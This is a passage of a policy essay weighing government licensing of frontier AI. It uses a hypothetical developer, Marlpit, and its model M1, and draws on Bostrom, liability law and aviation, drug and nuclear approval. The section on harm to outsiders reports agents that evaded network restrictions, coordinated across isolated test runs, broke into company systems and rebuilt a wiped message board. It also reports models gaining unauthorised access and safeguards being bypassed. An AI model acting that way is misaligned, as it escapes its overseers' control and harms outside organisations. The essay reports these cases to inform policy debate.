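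Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might ban nuclear physics research, but scientists would guess the reason and the secret would get out. They might confiscate glass, but pieces of it would remain everywhere. Attackers would destroy many cities before the police had imposed enough control to stop them. In reality the bomb needed rare materials, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

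Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing crimes, and the world has no dependable way of solving the most serious problems between states. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody has good grounds for being confident that it is false.

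If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, the world would have about 8,000 such people. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut the risk from an easy weapon of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one attacker or many thousands. For example, if the number needed is equally likely to lie anywhere across five powers of ten, halving the number of potential attackers is a shift of 0.3 of a power of ten, or 6 per cent of that range.

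Bostrom regards licensing and similar controls as partial protection against some black balls. He suggests licensing requirements to discourage amateur genetic engineering, background checks in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that people need not own the machines. The last idea resembles selling access to an AI model whose weights stay on the company's servers. Such measures work best in the first few years, when a dangerous technology still needs special equipment and expertise, and screening the few people who have both can make a difference.

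He thinks general protection would require far more effective policing and global governance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He concedes that such a system could help a despotic government crush opposition or let an intolerant majority impose its views, and that even building one and leaving it switched off would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He does not say whether the protection would be worth it.

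The hypothesis therefore supports the demand for AI licences less directly than it first appears to, because the argument for licensing is strongest while dangerous AI remains expensive. Governments can control a dangerous technology that needs a billion dollars' worth of chips through the few companies that have them, without watching everybody. If a dangerous technology runs on a home computer, licensing companies would achieve little, and the surveillance Bostrom describes would have to extend to the whole population.

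### Resilience as an alternative

Some researchers would rather prepare society for powerful AI than restrict who has it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and they recommend resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. They reject what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences to build or distribute powerful AI, export controls and bans on open-weight models.

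They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, criminals can ignore a licence requirement, and monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. They also think nonproliferation creates new dangers. If a few licensed companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model affects thousands of products, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. Fewer outside researchers could study the models closely. And a society that relied on keeping AI scarce would be poorly prepared if someone leaked a model's weights.

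Their other objection is about legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they put predictions of AI catastrophe in this category. A supporter of licensing could apply the same principle to Marlpit's belief that M1 is safe. People who live near a hospital that M1 could help criminals to attack may reasonably reject that belief, and they get no say in M1's release.

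Resilience would protect the targets of an attack. Against biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor favour limits on access to dangerous materials and equipment, which help whether or not the attacker used AI. Against cyberattacks, they want software developers to use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them. Some of these measures are also regulation. In their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they call for better screening of orders for synthetic biology products, which is close to what Bostrom proposes. They disagree with supporters of licensing mostly about where to put the controls.

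The 2026 essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is a normal technology. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not expect, and he thinks this justifies stopping companies from selling some products. They reply that nuclear controls were enforceable, at enormous cost, because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, and that AI has no equivalent. They also recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

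The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, gives a more fundamental reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to begin improving itself in a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years, and to become able to do things that Narayanan and Kapoor assume it can't. Companies already use their models to help design the next ones, so the beginning of such a loop is no longer hard to imagine. If the forecasters are right, defences that take a decade to build would arrive too late. Bostrom adds that for some weapons an adequate defence may be much harder to develop than the weapon, or may never exist.

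Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their measures, such as encouraging the release of open-weight models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course. They also admit that resilience requires a lot from the state. Congress would have to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies to improve their security. Restricting a few AI companies is much simpler, which helps explain why governments find it tempting. The release of Anthropic's Mythos model pushed American policy towards tighter control. In June 2026, the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warned that such control could divert money and political attention from repairing vulnerable computer systems.

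Most resilience measures are compatible with licensing, so a government can do both. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) urge societies to adapt because controlling which AI systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Their co-author Markus Anderljung was also lead author on the 2023 paper that made the early case for licensing. The main conflict is over open-weight models, which Narayanan and Kapoor want to encourage but a licensing authority might have to forbid.

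### How long a licence can hold

How much time licensing gains depends partly on how fast costs fall. Suppose M1 has a dangerous ability that costs $100 million to produce today, and that this cost falls by two-thirds each year. Only Marlpit and a few rivals can afford to produce it now, but after four years it will cost about $1.2 million, which a small company or a well-funded criminal group can afford.

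The time it takes for the cost to reach a given budget is

years = ln(starting cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

where the yearly factor is 3 in this example. The threefold rate is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after four years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $6.3 million | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | $1.2 million | 4.2 years |
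| Tenfold | $10,000 | 2 years |

Suleyman made a similar forecast in 2023. He told Marketplace that about 20 organisations could then train really powerful models, and that 200 million people would probably be able to within a decade because computation was getting much cheaper. If costs fell to a third of their level each year for ten years, a $100 million project would cost about $1,700, which hundreds of millions of people could afford.

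A licence for frontier models would still have some use. Companies at the frontier keep spending more to reach new abilities, so officials would still see each new danger first in a handful of firms. But they would lose control of the older dangers one by one. To keep control of the ability in M1, they would have to lower their threshold from $100 million to about $1.2 million within four years and supervise far more people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict this, writing that effective restrictions would require "increasingly draconian measures".

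The calculation probably overestimates the period, because it assumes everyone must develop the ability from scratch. Someone who downloads an open-weight model pays nothing for its training, and a thief or a foreign developer may not wait for prices to fall. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. If so, a national licence that does not cover open-weight models might delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months, regardless of training costs.

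Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of an ability and its wide availability (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that using these buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep AI scarce permanently. If Marlpit's tests showed that M1 could break into hospital networks, hospitals would have time to repair their networks before that ability became widely available. A licence could lengthen that period by keeping M1's weights off the internet, but it would do little to protect a hospital that made no repairs in the meantime.

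## The argument for government permission, premise by premise

The case for making Marlpit get permission before it trains or releases M1 has six premises:

1. Some AI models could do grave harm to people who never agreed to the risk.
2. Once a company has released such a model, nobody may be able to undo the harm.
3. Competition keeps companies from holding back alone.
4. Courts and liability act too late, or cannot make the loss good.
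5. A public authority is the legitimate body to decide.
6. That authority can decide well enough to do more good than harm.

Someone who accepts all six has a strong reason to favour licensing. Someone who rejects one of them may still want a weaker rule.

### Harm to people who never agreed to the risk

A skydiver chooses to take a risk, but if criminals use M1 to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients will have had no say in Marlpit's decision to release it.

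The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 showed that AI models can affect outsiders in this way. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how it happened. Between May and July, OpenAI was training and testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents got past network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board and restarted the tests, the agents built a new one within days. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access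 to real organisations' systems.

The OpenAI incident injured nobody and did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Evan Hubinger, who tests the alignment of Anthropic's models, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Both estimates are personal judgements. A UN panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, was more cautious in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It said the incident combined a goal the developers had not intended, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat uncertainty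 about the risk as evidence that AI will remain controllable.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the incident was mainly a failure of corporate oversight, which the panel wrongly presented as a technical mystery. A supporter of licensing can accept this, because Hugging Face was equally exposed whether the fault lay in OpenAI's models or its management, and a licence can require competent management. The criticism weakens the case for licensing only if the threat of lawsuits would have been enough to make OpenAI more careful.

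The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were off. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent).

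The result is imprecise because there were only nine successes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also consistent with no effect. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps. A very large effect from the models of mid-2025 is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

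AI helped much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

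One explanation for the difference is that AI cannot supply the manual skill that laboratory work requires. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this by rereading the trial's notebooks and chat transcripts. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right DNA fragments, but only 12 finished, which suggested that most had failed at the manual work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method. Of the people with a workable plan, therefore, 41 per cent succeeded, and bad advice from the models explained part of the failure. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) add that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

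These findings support the claim that some models could do grave harm, though they don't show how likely that harm is. The trial's small effect gives little reassurance about current models, which are more than a year newer than those tested.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The second premise matters most if M1's weights get out, because they can't then be recalled, or if someone uses M1 to do something irreversible, such as releasing a virus. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that in such cases people have meaningful control only if they can stop a decision before its effects become permanent.

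The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chaired, put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. A dangerous ability that appears in a closed model is therefore likely to reach open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. Safeguards offer limited protection even when a model runs on a company's own servers, since sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could bypass them about half the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 per cent, and attackers given 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 97 per cent of the time. Misuse of open-weight models is even harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

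An opponent of licensing can reply that much of the dangerous material is already public. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23 per cent of the highest-performing specialised biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open-source. Only 3 per cent of 375 tools had any safeguards. Such tools often need far less computation than frontier models, so a licensing requirement with a high compute threshold would not cover many of them.

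This reply is persuasive if M1 can do nothing that a freely downloadable model cannot. It is much weaker if M1 would be the first model with a dangerous ability, because refusing permission could then delay that ability becoming permanently available to the public. The second premise therefore mainly supports requiring a licence for models with new abilities, especially for releasing their weights.

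### Competition and the calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", as reported in The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei's reasons were that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents might do.

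Sam Altman agreed the same day. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. Dario Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training. He thought some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety.

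If the heads of rival companies all think progress is too fast, it may seem odd that they don't slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that they could in theory do so at any time. The table gives the usual explanation, with invented scores for how much Marlpit likes each outcome. Its rival has the same preferences.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
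| Marlpit slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Marlpit races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever its rival does, Marlpit does better by racing, and the rival reasons the same way. So both race and score 1, although each would score 3 if both slowed down. Now suppose a government penalizes racing by 2 points. Racing then scores 2 if the rival slows down and −1 if it doesn't, so slowing down becomes the better choice in both cases.

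Real AI companies have a lot of money at stake. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A company with such commitments could lose its place at the frontier if it slowed down and its competitors didn't.

But competition can also make companies safer. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to copy Anthropic's use of outside evaluators is some evidence for his view, though admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up its lead.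 The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence by racing there itself.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is wary of the proposal's source. Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and a slowdown could help preserve its lead. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but Altman and Musk also supported the idea, and they had less to gain from preserving the companies' current ranking.

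The calls did not produce a binding rule. President Trump attributed the concerns to "very negative forces". On 29 September, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read the accord as a message to companies to press ahead and police themselves. Senators in both parties expected none of three AI bills in Congress to move, including one from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*. In November, Amodei outlined principles for a law but still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

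The premise about competition is therefore well supported, but it supports any rule that binds every company. A tax on very large training runs, or a legal limit on the speed of development with heavy fines, might work just as well as a licence.

### Courts, liability and insurance

A government could let Marlpit release M1 and make Marlpit pay for any harm. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that Marlpit failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult if nobody has settled what that means for a new kind of model. Under strict liability, Marlpit pays for the harm M1 causes, however careful it was.

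Strict liability has an advantage over licensing because no official has to predict which models are dangerous. Marlpit knows M1 best and has a reason to spend money on safety whenever doing so would prevent a larger loss. If M1 has a one-in-100 chance of causing $200 billion in damage, the expected loss is $2 billion, so a $500 million safeguard that removes the risk is worth buying.

But suppose Marlpit's assets are worth only $10 billion. It can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $100 million, and the safeguard looks too expensive. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is worst for the largest disasters, which are also the ones people most want to prevent.

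Compulsory insurance is meant to correct this. If the law required Marlpit to insure M1 for $200 billion, an insurer would charge at least $2 billion, offer a large discount for the safeguard, and inspect Marlpit's work. Marlpit could not release M1 if no insurer would cover it, so insurers would in effect be issuing the licence.

Insurers can price risks such as house fires because they happen often enough to count, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. If one analyst puts the chance of the $200 billion disaster at one in 100 and another at one in 10,000, their minimum premiums are $2 billion and $20 million. Insurers also depend on their customers not all claiming at once, and a single flaw in M1 could affect thousands of organisations on the same day. They might therefore refuse to cover the full amount. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson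 Act of 1957 requires operators to carry private insurance and share further losses, but it caps their total liability, which leaves the public with the risk of losses above the cap.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages to cover disasters too large to compensate. Suppose Marlpit's carelessness creates a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion. The same carelessness also creates a one-in-ten chance of a small accident. If a court would add $10 billion to the damages for the small accident, Marlpit would face an expected cost of $1 billion, which would give it a reason to be careful. This works only if the small accident happens first and the court can estimate the risk of the disaster.

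After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, ordinary compensation would cover only the minimal damage that occurred, not what a more capable set of agents might have done. Causation could also be hard to prove. If a criminal attacked a hospital with a modified copy of M1 and several other programs, Marlpit could blame the criminal, the modifier or the hospital's poor security, and the case could take years. If patients had died, compensation could not undo that harm.

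Tucker and colleagues still regard corporate liability as a tried and tested remedy that the UN panel neglected. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation, but he thinks regulation is needed too. Mowshowitz agrees. Liability alone does seem inadequate for catastrophes, but the fourth premise is much weaker for a faulty medical summary or a biased loan decision, where the victims can sue and Marlpit can pay.

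### Who has the right to decide

At present Marlpit's managers decide whether M1 is safe enough. They know the model well, but they answer to the company's owners, who profit from the release, and the people at risk cannot remove them. Company governance can also fail. Smith points to November 2023, when OpenAI's board abruptly dismissed Altman, who returned after a struggle in which five of the six board members lost their seats. The public had no say in his dismissal or his return.

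Independent experts have less to gain from a release. But knowing how likely M1 is to cause harm isn't enough to decide how much risk a society should accept in return for new medicines. Experts can have conflicts of interest too. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside evaluators who work at AI companies can warn and publish, but they generally can't stop a release.

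An international body would fit the risk better, since an attack with M1 could hurt people in any country, but no such body has the power to stop Marlpit. An international body would also be more remote from voters, and many of the governments that appoint its members are not elected.

An elected legislature has the best claim of the four. Citizens can vote it out, it already makes rules about risks that some people impose on others, and it can have experts do the testing while it decides how much risk is acceptable. But foreigners bear some of the risk and have no vote, and a government that wants M1 for its army is not a neutral judge. Officials could also use the power against companies they dislike.

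The public gives elected governments only qualified support. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many felt the same way about companies developing it responsibly. Far more worried that regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far. A Gallup survey the same year found that 80 per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and people who want safety rules may be thinking of disclosure or testing rather than licences.

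The premise also gives weaker support for licensing than some supporters suppose, because a legislature's right to decide would include the right to decide against licensing.

### Permissionless innovation

In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models without asking permission first, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they arise, through lawsuits, consumer protection law, competition, education and changing habits. He also argues that policy built around worst-case scenarios prevents the best outcomes. His favourite example is the internet, which American companies developed largely without permission and which nobody could have planned.

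People who oppose requiring permission, whether or not they trust companies, think that nobody knows enough to judge an invention before people have used it, and that officials are biased towards refusal. An official who approves a harmful model may lose her job, but nobody will blame her for refusing one that would have led to a cure, because the patients it would have saved will never know. Requiring permission also favors large firms, which can more easily spare the lawyers and time needed to get it.

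Delaying AI can also lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei, who wants AI to advance more slowly, thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

The disagreement can be put as a comparison. A licence saves more lives than it costs if

reduction in the chance of disaster × deaths in the disaster > length of the delay × lives the model would save each year

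Suppose a new AI model would save 100,000 lives a year, and requiring a licence would delay it by six months. The delay would lose 50,000 lives. If the disaster the licence is meant to prevent would kill 10 million people, the licence must reduce the probability of that disaster by more than half a percentage point to save more lives than it loses. If the model would save only 1,000 lives a year, the threshold falls to 0.005 percentage points. How much a licence reduces the probability depends on the officials as well as on the danger. If they can't tell dangerous models from safe ones, the licence still delays the model but does almost nothing to prevent a disaster.

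Thierer accepts precaution where a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Supporters of licensing think a few models may pose irreversible and catastrophic harms, and that waiting for proof that such a harm is highly probable would mean waiting for the disaster. Thierer's side can reply that if the mere possibility of catastrophe were enough, almost any invention would call for precaution. Both sides can agree that most AI needs no licence and still disagree about how much evidence of danger justifies one for M1.

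### What each kind of rule has to assume

Weaker rules require fewer of the six premises, or require them in a milder form.

| Rule | What it has to assume | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Models can harm outsiders, and courts can make developers pay | Officials who can judge a model before release |
| Disclosure | Harm is possible, and the public has a right to information about it | Proof that harm is irreversible, or officials who can weigh risks against benefits |
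| Mandatory testing without a veto | Harm is possible, and testers can find it | Agreement on how much risk is acceptable |
| Power to block a release | Some harm is grave enough that warnings and later payment will not do, and officials can recognise the worst cases in time | Officials who can judge every model |
| Licence | All six premises, for every model that needs one | Very little |

The premise about competition supports any of these rules that binds all the companies. Even if the premise were false, some companies might still be too careless to trust. The case for a licence needs the premise to answer people who would rely on voluntary restraint.

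The choice between a licence and a power to block matters most when the official can't decide. If her tests of M1 are inconclusive on the planned release day, only a licence delays the release, and patients whom M1 might have helped have to wait. The delay is better only if a wrong release would be much worse than a needless delay and more time would help her find the answer.

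## How approval works for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors

US regulators have been trying for decades to tell dangerous aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors from safe ones, and people who want AI to be licensed usually model their proposals on one of these approval systems. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for systems in which a company may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until experiments have satisfied a regulator that it is safe.

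### Certifying an aircraft

Nobody may fly a civil aircraft in the United States without an airworthiness certificate, a rule that the National Academies trace to a 1926 law. The manufacturer first needs a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for the factory. Each finished aircraft then gets its own airworthiness certificate.

*How it Works* (2026), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how the agency approves an aircraft design. The manufacturer presents the aircraft to the FAA and applies for approval. The FAA draws up a "certification basis", the list of rules that the design must meet, and writes special conditions for any new feature that existing rules don't cover. The manufacturer proposes a test, analysis, inspection or simulation to show that the design meets each rule, and the FAA reviews these plans before testing starts. The manufacturer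 then runs the ground and flight tests, while FAA staff inspect the prototypes and oversee the flights. The process takes five to nine years for a new type of aircraft and three to five for a changed version of an existing one, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*.

The FAA can also order repairs to aircraft already in service, or ground them. It grounded the Boeing 787 for three and a half months in 2013 after batteries caught fire, and the 737-9 MAX in early 2024 until inspectors had checked the fleet.

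Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines made about 90 million flights and had one passenger death. The run of very safe years ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

Licensing explains only part of this record. Deaths per passenger fell by 95 per cent in the 20 years to 2018, but the certificate requirement was already about 70 years old when that period began. Investigators had studied each crash, and the FAA had turned many of their findings into new rules. US airlines make more than ten million flights a year, so even rare faults eventually show up. An authority that licensed frontier models would start without comparable experience.

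### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reconstructs what went wrong. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On the first flight that crashed, that sensor was faulty, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

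US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, who act as the agency's representatives. The FAA meant this for well-understood, low-risk parts of a design. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing, or 32 per cent. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 per cent, including the plans that contained MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. About 45 FAA staff oversaw 1,500 Boeing representatives. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39 per cent of these representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure".

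Boeing mentioned MCAS to the FAA in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasise it (Insurance Journal, 2020). It later changed the software significantly without submitting certification documents for the changes, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

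The committee's staff concluded that the rules were fundamentally flawed if an aircraft model could comply with them and still crash twice in five months. They thought certifying the MAX as a new aircraft, rather than as a version of a 1967 design, might have exposed the problem. A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation disagreed, saying its experts did not think a new certificate would have led to closer scrutiny. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect".

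The FAA was also slow to use its power to withdraw approval. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, and the grounding lasted 20 months.

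US airlines were near their safest in 2018, even though four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft that year. Delegation failed with the Boeing 737 MAX because the FAA had delegated work on a new feature that it did not understand, and the Boeing employees who did understand it had reasons to stay quiet.

In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft. From September 2025 Boeing and the agency issued some of them in alternate weeks. The FAA found that quality was comparable and returned the work to Boeing in July 2026 (FAA, 2026). This was a good test of whether Boeing's employees could check that an aircraft matched its approved design, but it didn't test whether they would speak up about a dangerous design. An AI authority would need Marlpit's staff to do that if it relied on them to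 evaluate M1.

### Approving a drug

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required proof that new drugs worked.

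A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA a plan for human trials, which it may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. The trials usually take years, beginning with small groups and sometimes ending with thousands of patients. The company pays for and runs the trials, but it agrees with FDA staff on the "end points", the outcomes that will count as success. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives the example of a shrinking tumour, which can stand in for recovery from cancer because doctors can measure it sooner. When the company applies for approval, the FDA usually takes six to ten months to examine the data and decide whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular disease.

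The FDA has much less control once a drug is on sale, as the AI Now Institute points out. In 2011 the agency gave early approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019 a larger trial found that it did not work. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the manufacturer contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

Approval often leaves risks undiscovered. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 (32 per cent) later received a serious new safety warning or were withdrawn for safety reasons, typically after about four years. Only three were withdrawn, so doctors could keep using most of the others with more care. That would not be possible with an AI model whose first serious failure was a catastrophe.

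### What company fees did to drug reviews

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews. In return, the agency hired more reviewers and accepted deadlines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

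The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approval had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs could have taken away at most 56,000. But the deadlines may have led to worse decisions. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and his colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but Downing's team found a similar pattern in 2017.

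The AI Now Institute raises a different concern: the FDA has to submit its budgets to the companies that pay its fees, which could give them leverage over it. An AI authority could reduce this danger if the legislature set the fees without negotiating with developers. The authority would still have to decide what happens when a deadline arrives and the evidence is unclear. If M1 were approved automatically on that date, its developer would no longer need the authority's permission, and the authority could only block M1 by objecting before the deadline.

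### Licensing a reactor

The US government at first held a monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of fissile material (the fuel for bombs and reactors) and of the plants that produced it. Companies could work on reactors as contractors but could not own them. The law also made information about nuclear weapons and fissile material secret from the moment anyone created it.

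The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors if the Atomic Energy Commission gave them a licence. The government kept its monopoly on weapons and owned the reactor fuel for another ten years. The commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Critics thought these duties conflicted, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its licensing work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

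The history of nuclear licensing is an awkward precedent for AI. Nuclear licences allowed companies to do what had previously been forbidden, and the agency that issued them already employed many of the country's nuclear experts. An AI licensing requirement would take away Marlpit's current freedom to train M1 without permission, and most of the expertise is in companies like Marlpit. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see the nuclear secrecy rules as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but expect such a policy to face a difficult free-speech challenge in court. They think licensing would be easier to defend.

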